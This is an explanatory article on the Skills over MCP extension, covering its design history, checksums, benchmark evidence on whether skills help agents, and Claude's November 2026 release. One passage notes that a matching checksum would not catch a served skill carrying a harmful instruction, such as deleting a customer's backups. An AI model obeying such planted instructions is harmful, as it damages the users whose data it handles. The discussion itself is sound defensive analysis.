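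Developers who tried the drafts in working clients found at least one practical problem. A skill's address looks enough like a file path that a model may give it to an ordinary file tool, which then looks for it on the user's disk. This happened in a client called fast-agent. When olaservo added skills to goose, another open-source agent, its file tools rejected such addresses.

### From the index to two methods

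*Skills Over MCP* (Jones, 2026) still described `skill://index.json` on 18 June. Arcade's account dates from between 26 August, when OpenAI released support for the draft, and the merge in September. By then two new methods, `skills/list` and `skills/get`, had replaced the index, and both are in the final version.

The charter records the outcome but doesn't explain it. A likely reason is that the index had lost its main advantage, which in March was that the extension didn't have to wait for a new version of MCP. The final extension requires the 2026-07-28 revision, so developers had to update their clients and servers anyway, and adding two methods by then took little extra work. The Tasks extension had also already added methods of its own.

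The methods also let a client receive the list as an ordinary protocol reply, instead of reading a file and interpreting its contents. A client that already knows a skill's address can use `skills/get` to request that skill's details without downloading the whole list. This may serve some of the purposes templates were meant to serve.

Checksums also returned in the final version, but they don't explain the change of method, because the index could have included them, as the web version does.

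The final design is a compromise between the two camps, whether or not anyone planned it. Like helloeve's proposal, it has a method called `skills/list`, so in how it lists skills it resembles a new protocol element. The files are still resources, as pja-ant proposed.

The group also dropped a feature from a late April draft that let a server send a whole skill as an archive, one compressed file. Arcade reports that the group cut archives because attackers can exploit the unpacking step. For instance, a malicious archive can contain a path that leads outside the intended folder, so unpacking it can overwrite a file elsewhere on the disk. Without archives, the client has to request each file separately.

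### How the final version works

Arcade's account, written shortly before the merge, and Cornelißen's, written after the release, agree on the methods and the checksums. The naming rule, the marker for generated skills and the size limits below follow Arcade's account.

The server first declares support for the extension by listing `io.modelcontextprotocol/skills` in its capabilities, with an empty object as the value. Arcade places this declaration in the reply to `initialize`. Yahhi moved two servers to the new extension and found that the exchange starts with `server/discover` instead under the 2026-07-28 revision (*Skills over MCP*, 2026).

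Each file in a skill has an address made up of `skill://`, the skill's path and the file's path within the skill. In `skill://hosting/restore-backup/SKILL.md`, the skill's path is `hosting/restore-backup`. The last part of that path, `restore-backup`, must match the name in SKILL.md, so the client can read the skill's name from the address.

The server's developer chooses the parts of the address before the skill's name. `hosting` is only a folder name and doesn't identify a company, although it appears where a web address would have its domain. Two servers can use the same address for different skills, so the client has to track which server each skill came from. Claude Code puts the server's name in front of the skill's, as in Yahhi's `/aimyear:aim`.

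The client then sends `skills/list`. For each skill, the server returns

- the address of its SKILL.md file;
- the front matter, which is the block at the top of SKILL.md with the name and description;
- a revision, which identifies the version of the skill;
- a manifest, which lists every file with its address, size and SHA-256 checksum.

`skills/get` returns the same entry for a single skill. Neither method delivers the files themselves.

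The manifest is the long list of files that the reviewer had objected to in spring. However, it goes to the client, and the model needs only the skill's name and description. If each line took 200 bytes, the manifest for a skill with 500 files would add 100,000 bytes to the client's download and nothing to the model's context window.

The client gets a file by sending `resources/read` with the file's address. It can request files one at a time as the job requires, as described by mcp-use, a toolkit for building servers. It can also download a whole skill in advance, as fast-agent does. Fast-agent refuses any file whose checksum doesn't match the manifest. In both cases the client knows each file's expected size before requesting it.

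Some skills can't have fixed checksums because the server writes them for a particular user or organisation. The instructions might include the customer's subscription plan or the approval policy of the user's company. The developer marks the files of such a skill as dynamic instead of giving checksums. The client then has nothing to compare the files with, so it can't tell an intended difference from an unwanted one. If a server has only a few versions of a skill, such as one for each subscription plan, its developer may do better to publish them as separate skills with ordinary checksums.

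A skill can have at most 512 files and a total size of 16 MB. A skill with 512 files can therefore average about 32 KB per file, which is plenty for written instructions but not for video or large datasets. The limits let client developers plan how much storage and memory they need. Delivery can still be slow, since downloading every file in 50 skills with ten files each would take 500 requests.

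Clients can set lower limits. Arcade reports that OpenAI's August version accepted five skills from a server, with up to 100 files and 5 MB in each. A skill with 200 files would meet the specification but not work there. OpenAI also copied the skills when a developer submitted a plugin, so later changes on the server didn't reach users. Arcade had considered automatic updates the main attraction of the extension. But MCP extensions are optional, and the working group can't dictate how clients behave.

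### A skill with two files

Suppose a hosting company's server offers a skill for restoring lost data. The skill is invented. Its SKILL.md file is 246 bytes long:

```
---
name: restore-backup
description: Restores a customer database from a backup.
---
1. Find the latest backup made before the data was lost.
2. Read approvers.txt and get approval from that many people.
3. Restore the backup to a new database.
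```

The other file, `approvers.txt`, contains a single character, the digit 2.

When the client sends `skills/list`, the server returns an entry with the following information. The layout here is simplified, and the checksum of SKILL.md is omitted:

```
Address:      skill://hosting/restore-backup/SKILL.md
Name:         restore-backup
Description:  Restores a customer database from a backup.
Revision:     7

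Files:
  skill://hosting/restore-backup/SKILL.md
    Size:     246 bytes
    SHA-256:  (omitted)

  skill://hosting/restore-backup/approvers.txt
    Size:     1 byte
    SHA-256:  d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03
              019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35
```

The client adds the name and description to the model's context. Later the user writes that somebody has overwritten last week's orders. The model selects the skill as relevant, and the client reads SKILL.md from the server, calculates its checksum and compares it with the one in the manifest. The checksums match, so the client gives the model the text.

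The second instruction refers to `approvers.txt`. The client works out the full address from the location of SKILL.md and requests the file:

```json
{
  "method": "resources/read",
  "params": {
    "uri": "skill://hosting/restore-backup/approvers.txt"
  }
}
```

Without its routine fields, the reply is:

```json
{
  "result": {
    "contents": [
      {
        "uri": "skill://hosting/restore-backup/approvers.txt",
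        "mimeType": "text/plain",
        "text": "2"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The client checks this file too. The model now has instructions that require two approvals before it calls the server's tool for restoring a backup. Loading the skill hasn't run any code. Yahhi describes the same sequence in Claude Code, which reads the skill's SKILL.md, checks its SHA-256 hash and puts the text into the chat.

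Now suppose the company decides that one approval is enough and changes the 2 to a 1. The file is still one byte long, but its checksum is different:

| Contents of `approvers.txt` | Size | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| `2` | 1 byte | `d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35` |
| `1` | 1 byte | `6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b` |

The server's next reply to `skills/list` has the new checksum and a new revision. The checksum of SKILL.md stays the same, because that file hasn't changed.

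Yahhi lets clients keep the list for five minutes before requesting it again, so a client may still have the old one. If that client reads `approvers.txt`, it has a file containing 1 and a manifest with the checksum for 2. It should reject the file and request the list again. The same file then passes the check against the new list.

### What a matching checksum proves

A matching checksum shows that the client has exactly the bytes that the manifest describes. In theory two different files can have the same SHA-256 checksum, but nobody has published such a pair. The check will therefore catch a damaged download, a stored copy that somebody has altered, or a file that the server has changed since it sent the manifest.

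A matching checksum doesn't show that the instructions are safe or correct. In the example, each version of `approvers.txt` matches its own manifest, although one requires half as many approvals. The checksum would also match if the skill included an instruction to delete the customer's backups.

The checksum also does not show who wrote the file, because anyone can calculate one without a key. The manifest and the files come from the same server, so an attacker who controls the server can change a file and put the new checksum in the manifest. A digital signature could show that the holder of a particular secret key had approved the file.

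pja-ant's reason for leaving checksums out in March was therefore sound as far as it went. For a file that the client has just received over a secure connection, a checksum from the same server adds little protection. It is more useful later, when the client wants to know whether a skill is still the one it received before. Cornelißen reports that a user's approval applies to one exact manifest. If a client saved the manifest in which `approvers.txt` had the checksum for 2, it can tell that the version with 1 is not the one the user approved.

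## What tests showed about whether skills help

A client can confirm that a skill arrived intact, but the skill is useful only if the model opens it and does better work as a result. Several research groups have measured how much skills improve a model's work, but there is much less evidence on how often models open skills without being told to.

### Whether models open skills

The working group examined whether skills help while its proposal was still a draft. According to Jones, models often ignored the skills a server offered and tried its tools directly, sometimes failing before they found the skill. Sending an instruction to read the skill first helped, but models followed it less reliably as the context grew, which is a problem because long jobs are the most likely to need a written procedure.

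Jones doesn't name the models or tasks or give any counts, so the account shows the direction of the results but not their strength. The Skills Over MCP Working Group's *Decision Log* (2026) leaves detailed results to a separate file, `experimental-findings.md`.

Models also leave installed skills unopened. mcp-methods' *Writing Effective Skills* quotes Anthropic's guidance for skill writers, which says that Claude tends to "undertrigger" skills and recommends making descriptions "a little bit pushy". A good description says when to use the skill and when not to. Anthropic's skill for Word documents, for example, tells the model not to use it for PDFs or spreadsheets. After Anthropic used a tool to revise the descriptions of six public skills, Claude chose more reliably when to use five of them (Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*).

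In *Measuring Claude Code Skill Activation With Sandboxed Evals*, Spence found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the right skill 55% of the time without hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at set points. With either of two hooks that prompted it to consider its skills, Sonnet opened the right one in all 22 test cases. The smaller Haiku 4.5 had reached 84% and 80% with the same hooks. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less prompting.

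Small details of the client can greatly affect whether a model uses a served skill. The working group's guide for client developers, in a revision titled *docs(skills): point SKILL.md files at SEP-2640 and cover archive distribution*, reports a demonstration in which the model opened the skill on its first call about 90% of the time when the list of skills showed the server's name, and about 33% of the time when it didn't. The model needed both the file's address and the server's name to read a file, and when the name wasn't listed, it either made one up or skipped the call. The guide doesn't name the model or give the number of runs, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance unless there were very few runs.

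The guide suggests either adding the server's name to each entry in the list or letting the client identify the server from the address. *Add Skills-over-MCP SEP support to host* (olaservo, 2026), which adds served skills to fast-agent, uses the second approach. This works as long as no two connected servers use the same address.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of installed and served skills in Claude also comes from Ola Hungerford (olaservo on GitHub), whom Model Context Protocol's *Skills Over MCP Charter* lists as one of the working group's two leads. Hungerford's server, skilljack, delivers skills through an ordinary tool. Glama's *Skill Evals* describes seven tests that can give Claude the same skills from skilljack or from a folder on disk. Some of the skills include an instruction to write an odd phrase, such as `SKILLJACK_GREETING_SUCCESS`, so that a script can check whether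 Claude followed them.

In early runs, Claude opened installed skills more readily than served ones because of a difference in wording. The description of Claude Code's built-in tool for opening skills includes an instruction to use it immediately, labelled "a BLOCKING REQUIREMENT". After Hungerford put similar language in skilljack's tool description, Claude opened served skills about as readily as installed ones. The documentation has no counts, and the final extension uses a different method from skilljack's tool. Still, the result suggests that the firmness of the client's instruction to open a skill matters more than the skill's source.

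Skilljack later ran into a different problem when Claude Code began leaving tool descriptions out of the context until they were needed. Skilljack had put its list of skills in its tool's description, so Claude never saw the list and stopped opening skills on its own. No error message appeared. According to Glama's *Skill Jack MCP*, the server now sends the list in its general instructions. Under the final extension, the client requests the list, so the client's developers, rather than the server's, decide where to put it and also choose the wording around it.

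### What SkillsBench measured

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran AI agents on the same 87 tasks with and without skills. It used 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program (such as Claude Code) that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Each combination tried each task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

The tasks came from fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering. Li and colleagues estimated that a human specialist would need at least an hour for 81 of them, and more than four hours for 28. A script decided whether each run passed, so the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work.

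Contributors had to supply skills that taught a whole class of problem, because a skill that contained a task's answer would make the test meaningless. Automated checks rejected skills that included a task's expected output or the exact commands of its solution. The task's instructions never named a skill, so the agent had to find the right one from the skills' descriptions.

On average, skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. The rate rose in all 18 combinations, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code went from 43.0% to 61.2%.

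Points are a slightly unfair measure, since an agent that already passes half the tasks has less room to improve. Li and colleagues therefore also calculated the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieved:

*g* = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) ÷ (100 − pass rate without)

For Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, the normalised gain is 18.2 ÷ 57.0, or about 32%. The model GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex gained 19.7, but their normalised gains were almost the same, at 38% and 37%.

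Skills can also make up for a weaker model. With skills, MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of the time, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them.

These averages probably overstate how much skills help with ordinary work. Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks if skills made no measurable difference. That is a reasonable way to build a sensitive test, but it removes many cases where a skill would be useless. Each remaining task also came with skills suited to it, which a real user may not have.

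Skills also make the context longer, and the tests did not compare them with irrelevant text of the same length. Extra text alone seems unlikely to explain the benefit, though, because the longest skills helped least.

Scores from different versions of SkillsBench are not comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) counts only 79 tasks in common between the current set of 87 and an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 have changed. The results also don't cover the models of autumn 2026, since the newest Claude model in the main comparison was Opus 4.8. Better models may already have some of the information a skill provides. Anthropic has suggested that a description of the desired result may eventually be enough, with the model working out the steps. However, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rates without skills and still gained 16 to 20 points with them.

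### Where skills did little or caused harm

The gains varied widely by field:

| Field | Gain in points | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
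| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding. The figure for media is based on only five tasks, so one unusual task could change it a lot.

Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in a model's training data. That data includes a lot of code and mathematics, but less about, for example, processing signals from a scientific instrument. If they are right, this is encouraging for served skills, because a vendor's knowledge of how its own tools fit together is often rare in training data too, especially if the tools are new.

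The effect of skills varied even more between individual tasks. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without. On a task that involved replaying a language model's cache, agents passed once without skills and 51 times with them. On a task about detecting network intrusions, they never passed without skills and passed 44 times with them.

Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer passes out of 54, which could be due to chance. But Li and colleagues read the agents' work on such tasks and found plausible causes. Some skills prescribed a much heavier procedure than the task needed. Others replaced a better method that the model would have chosen itself, or led it to use software that it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues propose that each skill state its expected cost, the cases it doesn't suit, and a simpler method to fall back on.

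The longest skills helped least. Compact skills raised scores by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, but detailed skills raised them by 14.5 and comprehensive documentation by 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer. Each task came with one fixed set of skills, so these comparisons are between different tasks, and those with the longest skills may have been harder to help with. Even so, a vendor would be unwise to expect a skill made from its entire manual to help as much as a short procedure.

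### Skills that models wrote themselves

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before attempting each task. All three did worse than with no skills at all:

| Agent | With its own skills | With curated skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

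Some of the skills presented incorrect information as fact. In other runs, the agent never opened the skills it had written, or it wrote them instead of working on the task.

This is a harsh test of a model's ability to write skills, because the agent had only its own knowledge to draw on and the skill could tell it little that it didn't already know. The experiment didn't test skills that a model drafts from a company's internal documents and an expert then corrects. The curated skills came from public repositories and contributors' experience, and models may have helped to write some of them. The experiment therefore shows that models shouldn't be left to invent procedures just before they need them, but not that a person has to write every word of a skill.

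### Choosing from many skills

Agents in SkillsBench usually opened the skills for their task, and most failures came later. The conditions were easier than those the working group experienced, which may explain the apparent inconsistency between the two. A SkillsBench agent typically had only a few skills to choose from, all of which someone had selected for its task.

Liu and colleagues made choosing a skill harder in steps, until agents had to search a collection of 34,000 real skills that might not include a good match. At 100 tokens each, the descriptions alone would take 3.4 million tokens, so an agent has to search for candidates before comparing them. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that pass rates fell at each step for all three models tested. In the most realistic setting, Kimi K2.5 passed 19.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% without any skills, and Qwen3.5-397B passed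 19.7% of the time, compared with 20.5% without. Weaker models spent effort loading and following irrelevant skills.

The drops below the starting point are small and, by themselves, weak evidence of harm. The loss of nearly all the benefit matters more. A skill that raises the pass rate when somebody hands it to the agent may do nothing if the agent has to find it.

Other tests use even larger collections. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey, lists one that tests skill selection itself, with 75 queries and about 80,000 candidate skills. Another sets 30 complete tasks, such as creating documents, and varies the size of the library from 200 to 200,000 skills. Agents also have trouble with too many tools. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use personal apps through MCP, found that agents did better when they could see only the tools from the relevant servers,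 especially when the context was long.

Someone who connects Claude to five servers will have far fewer than 34,000 skills, but even a short list can be confusing if its entries overlap. Jones gives an example in which the same request matches the descriptions of two skills: a payment company's skill for processing refunds, and a customer's own skill that says who must approve refunds.

### Whether the results apply to served skills

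Once a skill's text is in the context, the model reads the same words whether they came from a disk or a server, so a good procedure should still help when a server supplies it. Simply having a skill available may not bring the same benefit, because that also depends on how the client presents the skill and its files.

SkillsBench has some evidence on this, because three models worked in two harnesses each with identical skills:

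| Model | Gain in its maker's harness | Gain in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 points (Claude Code) | 11.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8 points (Gemini CLI) | 19.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.7 points (Codex) | 15.8 points |

Without skills, Opus 4.7 scored about the same in both harnesses, at 43.0% and 42.1%. With skills, it scored eight points higher in Claude Code than in the other. A server's developer therefore can't assume that a skill tested in one client will help as much in another.

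Served skills also differ from those in SkillsBench in that they aren't meant to rely on local code. Agents in SkillsBench could run scripts in their own workspace, and Li and colleagues noticed ready-made scripts with well-chosen settings among the features of the most helpful skills. A skill that depends on a local script may lose much of its value when a server sends it, though the vendor can often offer the same calculation as a tool on its server.

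*VISUALSKILL* (2026) compared two ways of delivering the same illustrated skills to agents that operate desktop software. The agents either read the skill's files from a folder or called an MCP tool, which returned the text and all its pictures together. Agents using the tool scored three to four percentage points higher than those reading from the folder, for example 27.6% compared with 23.6% on the word processor Writer. Agents reading from the folder had to fetch each picture separately and usually didn't do so.

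This result doesn't mean that MCP is a better way to deliver skills. In the final extension, the client also requests each file separately, so a served skill with many pictures could have the same problem as the folder unless the client fetches all the files and passes them on together. The agents also had instructions to consult the skill at every step, so the test can't show whether they would have opened it unprompted.

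Two other tests are closer to the purpose of Skills over MCP, because their skills explain the tools of a particular service. MCP-Persona tested the most downloaded skills for the workplace app Lark and the social network Rednote, along with improved versions that gave more detail about each tool and its parameters. The downloaded skills tended to help and the improved ones helped more, though the size of the gains depended on the model. This supports the idea that somebody who knows the tools well should write the skill.

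The database company Supabase tested agents on database migrations and security audits. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of a 2026 conference talk, agents with neither tools nor skills never met the security requirements, while agents with Supabase's MCP server and a skill succeeded on every security-critical task. The account gives no success rate for agents with the server alone and describes them only as capable but guessing at how to combine the tools, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the skill. Supabase was testing its own server, and the account doesn't specify how many tasks there were or whether the server delivered the skill.

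No one appears to have published a controlled test of Skills over MCP in Claude. Such a test would keep the model, tasks and skills the same and vary only whether the skills were absent, installed or sent by a server. It would measure how often Claude opened the right skill and how often it succeeded at the task.

Hungerford has written a test that could serve as a starting point, but published it without results. An agent has to review a real pull request (a proposed change to code) on GitHub, using a skill that prescribes three steps: open a draft review, add comments to it, and submit it. GitHub's tool also allows a shortcut that creates and submits a review in a single call. The agent passes only if it reads the skill before changing anything, completes all three steps and avoids the shortcut. Hungerford also removed an instruction that mentioned pull request workflows, because it might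 have pointed the agent towards the skill. The test's settings are in a file that Gemini CLI, goose and Codex can share.

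## The release of 24 November 2026 and its first weeks

Anthropic added Skills over MCP to Claude about ten weeks after the working group merged the final specification. The announcement also covered Tasks, Elicitation and File Uploads, but not every customer got all of them at once:

| Feature | Status | Pro, Max and Ultra | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills over MCP | Public beta | On by default | Available once an admin enables it | Coming soon |
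| Tasks | Generally available | Available | Rolling out | Rolling out |
| Elicitation | Generally available | Available | Rolling out | Rolling out |
| File Uploads | Announced as "rolling out soon" | Gradual beta | Beta, if an owner turns it on | Beta, if an owner turns it on |

The terms for skills come from Anthropic, and those for Tasks and Elicitation come from the reports by Cornelißen and 凤凰网. Pro, Max and Ultra are plans for individuals, while Team and Enterprise are for organisations. Enterprise was the only plan that did not get skills immediately, although Anthropic promotes them partly as a way to give Claude playbooks tailored to an organisation.

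Access for Team and Enterprise customers may have widened since. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps have no entry for such a change up to 30 November, but they have none for the original release of Skills, Tasks or Elicitation either, so the missing entry is weak evidence that access has not changed.

The release notes for 24 November describe a beta in which Claude can send a file to a connected app or save a file that the app offers. The entry doesn't use the name File Uploads, but it almost certainly describes the same feature. If so, some users began to get it on the day Anthropic announced it as coming soon.

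### How a file reaches a server

When Claude calls a tool, it writes the arguments itself. That works well for a city's name or a date but poorly for a document. A PDF isn't plain text, so it would first have to be converted to an encoding such as base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters. A 1.5 MB PDF becomes two million characters. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, Claude would have to write 500,000 tokens. The real number would probably be higher, because encoded data contains no ordinary words. A single wrong character could also damage the file.

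With File Uploads, Claude can send PDFs, spreadsheets and images to a server without passing them through the model's context window, according to 凤凰网. The client already handles all communication with servers, so presumably the model only indicates which file to send and the client transfers it. The model would then use about as many tokens to send a 10 MB file as a 10 KB one, and the server would get an exact copy.

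Claude Code already did something similar with files coming the other way. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a tool returns more than 50,000 characters of text, Claude Code normally saves the result to disk and gives Claude the file's location. Claude can then open the parts it needs. If a tool returns an image, Claude Code puts a copy in the conversation, possibly shrunk, and saves the original separately.

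Keeping a file out of the context window saves space, but it also lets Claude send a document it hasn't read. If the user has two versions of a contract with similar names, Claude may not notice that it has picked the old one. Claude still has to read the file for some jobs, such as copying the terms of an agreement into another system, and reading it uses tokens as before.

### What the first servers do with the new features

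Anthropic named three companies whose servers were already supplying skills to Claude. Shopify, which hosts online shops, uses skills to help Claude design and update a merchant's store from start to finish. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, uses them to introduce customers to its connector and set it up. Atlassian, which makes software for planning and documenting work, uses them to help Claude find and analyse information from across an organisation.

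The skill from Carta, which keeps records of who owns shares in private companies, was not yet available. It is meant to help Claude draft and issue equity from an uploaded document. File Uploads had only begun to reach users, which may be why the skill wasn't ready.

The Shopify skill comes closest to what the working group intended, since updating a store takes many steps with Shopify's own tools. HubSpot's skill is more modest but may be just as useful, because new users are the least likely to find and install a separate skill. However, these are one-line descriptions from a product announcement, with no figures on how much the skills improve Claude's work.

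Public examples of Tasks are harder to find. Cornelißen and 凤凰网 both name companies that use skills and companies that use elicitation, such as Supabase and GitHub, which use it to ask for approval. Neither names a company whose server runs Tasks in Claude. Anthropic's documentation mentions only kinds of job, such as exporting a report or building a program from source code.

Anthropic also published usage figures for MCP as a whole. Faisal reports that developers now download MCP's software development kits more than 700 million times a month, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Claude users can choose from more than 10,000 connectors, and more than 2,500 people have contributed to the protocol.

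The growth in downloads is impressive, but it doesn't measure growth in users. A company's build system may download the same kit every time it assembles a program, so a few busy projects can add thousands of downloads. The figures also cover every use of MCP, so they don't show how many of the 10,000 connectors offer skills. Most of the connectors' developers had no reason to add skills before November.

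### Skills in Claude Code

In the Claude Code terminal, a served skill appears as a command made up of the server's name, a colon and the skill's name. If a user has connected the invented hosting company's server under the name `hosting`, typing `/hosting:restore-backup` loads the skill for restoring a backup. Claude can also load the skill without the command if the skill's description fits the user's request.

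The name is longer if the server comes from a plugin or if the user added it as a connector on Claude's website. Cornelißen gives the example `claude_ai_Docs:pdf`. The prefix depends on how the user connected the server, not on which company runs it. If someone adds the same server both directly and as a connector, Claude Code uses the direct one and hides the connector. The skill's name should then lose its prefix, so instructions to type `/claude_ai_Docs:pdf` may not work for everybody.

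A server's prompts have names of the same form, with "(MCP)" after them in the menu. A user could easily mistake one for the other, although Claude can't open a prompt on its own.

Cornelißen gives 2.1.331 as the minimum version of Claude Code for served skills. But oaoage's *Claude Code の版ごとに変わったこと（日本語）*, an unofficial Japanese list of changes written by Claude and checked by the site's operator, places them in 2.1.332. It dates 2.1.331 to 23 November and 2.1.332 to 25 November, on either side of the announcement. Anthropic may have included the feature in 2.1.331 but not listed it until two days later. A user whose skills are missing can first install 2.1.332 or later to rule out an outdated version.

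#### When a skill doesn't appear

A common cause of missing skills is that the server doesn't yet support the 2026-07-28 revision, which Skills over MCP requires. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks whether a server supports the revision and, if it doesn't, connects in the older way. The problem is easy to miss because the user still gets the server's tools and only the skills are absent.

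Claude Code checks servers reached over ordinary web requests (HTTP), servers running on the user's machine, and connectors from Claude's website. It connects to all other servers in the older way. So a server that communicates only through WebSocket, which keeps a two-way connection open, can't supply skills to Claude Code even if its developer has written some.

A developer who has just upgraded a server may also have to wait for its skills to appear. If a server on the user's machine shut down when Claude Code last checked it, Claude Code may not check again for seven days, and a developer who has since fixed the server might conclude that the fix had failed. Setting the environment variable `MCP_PROTOCOL_NEGOTIATION` to `auto` makes Claude Code check sooner. Anthropic can also remotely keep a particular server on the older protocol, and the server's developer can't change that.

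Developers who use Claude Code's channels feature have a reason not to upgrade. Channels let a server push messages into a conversation unprompted, for instance to report that an automated test has failed. The new revision can't carry these messages, so Claude Code doesn't accept a server as a channel if it connects with that revision. But skills work only with the new revision, so a developer who wants both will probably have to run two servers.

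#### Number and size

The protocol limits each skill to 512 files and 16 MB. Claude Code also stops reading any single reply from a web server at 16 MiB (about 16.8 MB). A non-text file grows by a third when the server encodes it, so one larger than about 12.6 MB would exceed Claude Code's limit even though the protocol allows it.

Anthropic sets no maximum number of tools per server, and the practical limit is the space in the context window. If the same is true of skills, the limit depends on the length of their names and descriptions.

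Skills offer a way around the length limit on a server's general instructions. By default, Claude Code passes on only the first 4,096 characters of those instructions, up from 2,048 before version 2.1.296. A 5,000-token procedure is about 20,000 characters long, so Claude would receive only about the first fifth of it if the server put it there.

### Background jobs in Claude Code

Anthropic's documentation from before the November 2026 release describes two ways Claude Code could run a tool call in the background, so Claude did not have to wait for every call to finish. One was an early version of Tasks, in public beta from version 2.1.304. The other applies to ordinary tool calls in the main conversation. If one is still running after two minutes, Claude Code moves it to the background and Claude continues with other work.

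Tasks are still an improvement, because a call that Claude Code has moved to the background is the same fragile call as before:

| | Ordinary call moved to the background | Task on a remote server |
|---|---|---|
| When Claude can continue | After two minutes | When the server accepts the job |
| If the server sends no news | Claude Code ends the call after five minutes by default | Claude Code keeps checking the task's status |
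| Longest running time by default | About 28 hours | No limit in Claude Code |
| If the user exits Claude Code | The call ends | The job continues, and the user can follow it again by resuming the session |

The second row matters most for a long job. The invented server described earlier takes eight minutes to copy a company's orders. If it ran the job as an ordinary call and sent no progress notices, Claude Code would end the call with an error after five minutes. The server might keep copying, and Claude would have no reliable way to tell how much of the job was complete. If the server created a task instead, Claude Code would keep checking on it.

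While a task runs, the bottom of the screen shows a count such as "1 MCP task". The user can type `/tasks` to see the details and press `x` to stop a task. Pressing Esc, which interrupts Claude in other situations, doesn't stop a background task. When the task ends, a line appears in the conversation, but the result goes to Claude and the user has to ask for it. If Claude is idle, it starts working with the result unprompted.

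Claude Code labels every task as one that "survives exiting this session". The label is accurate for a server on another company's computers, but it can be misleading for a server on the user's own machine, which normally stops when Claude Code exits. Its unfinished jobs usually stop with it. Anthropic advises users to let such tasks finish before exiting, unless the server's documentation says the work will continue.

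Tasks are less useful when no user is present. When a script runs Claude Code with a single request, Claude Code doesn't use tasks at all. In longer sessions without a user, it can run a task, but if the server sends a question, Claude Code responds with a request to cancel the task. In the database example, the server would copy all the records and then receive the cancellation instead of an answer. A well-designed server would keep both tables, which is safe, but someone would then have to finish the job or clean up. A developer who expects customers to run a job unattended should therefore collect every decision before the task starts.

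Claude Code declares its support for tasks only in calls that can become tasks. A server that reuses the declaration from one call for the next will sometimes return a task that Claude Code rejects. The server also has to reply promptly, so it should accept the job before starting the work. By default, Claude Code waits at least 60 seconds for a web server to begin its reply.

Until version 2.1.317, Claude Code gave an error when an otherwise correct task lacked its creation time or lifetime. Current versions accept such a task, but the specification still requires both fields. A developer who tests only with a recent Claude Code could therefore publish a server that violates the specification and discover the mistake when somebody connects another client.

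### Questions to the user in Claude Code

When a server sends a question, Claude Code opens a dialog in the terminal with a form or a link. If Claude is working in a cloud session, the question can instead appear as a card on the web or in the desktop app. The user doesn't have to turn anything on.

If the list of tasks is open, the dialog with a task's question stays hidden until the user closes the list, so someone watching a task's progress may not see that it needs an answer. Since version 2.1.324, the user can put off a question by pressing Esc and reopen it later from the list, but the task's lifetime may run out in the meantime.

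Anthropic's documentation uses a prompt for a username and password as an example of a form, but the specification forbids such forms. Despite this example, users have good reason to be suspicious of any form that asks for a password.

A connector from Claude's website that still uses an older version of MCP can send forms but not links, so it can't use elicitation to have the user sign in to another service or make a payment. Claude Code also limits links to about 8,000 characters. Characters that need escaping, such as `%` and `&`, count as four each, so a link in which every third character is a `%` can be only about 4,000 characters long. When a link is too long, the user can only decline the request. Most links are far shorter, but a sign-in link that contains a lot of encoded data could reach the limit.

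A more important limitation is that a server can't treat an accepted elicitation as proof that a person read the question. Claude Code lets users write a hook, a script that runs at a set point, to answer elicitations without displaying the questions. This is convenient when the answer is always the same, such as which region to use, but a carelessly written hook could also accept a request to delete a database.

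Developers can also mark a tool with `anthropic/requiresUserInteraction`, which makes Claude Code ask for approval before every call to it. Users can't switch this off by choosing to allow the tool permanently. The client asks before the server receives the call. The mark is Anthropic's own addition to MCP, so other clients may ignore it. A developer of a tool that deletes data could sensibly combine the mark with an elicitation that tells the user exactly what the server is about to delete.

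### Other clients

Other clients loaded skills from servers before Claude did. OpenAI added support for the draft extension three months earlier, and developers had tried still earlier drafts in fast-agent and goose. Some servers also offered skills before the November release. Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, has offered them from its MCP server since 10 October.

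Far fewer clients can load skills from a server than can use skills at all. Anthropic counted 70-odd platforms that use the skill format, including the code editors Cursor and VS Code, but these may only read skills from a folder on the user's machine. To load them from a server, a client must also support the 2026-07-28 revision and the Skills extension.

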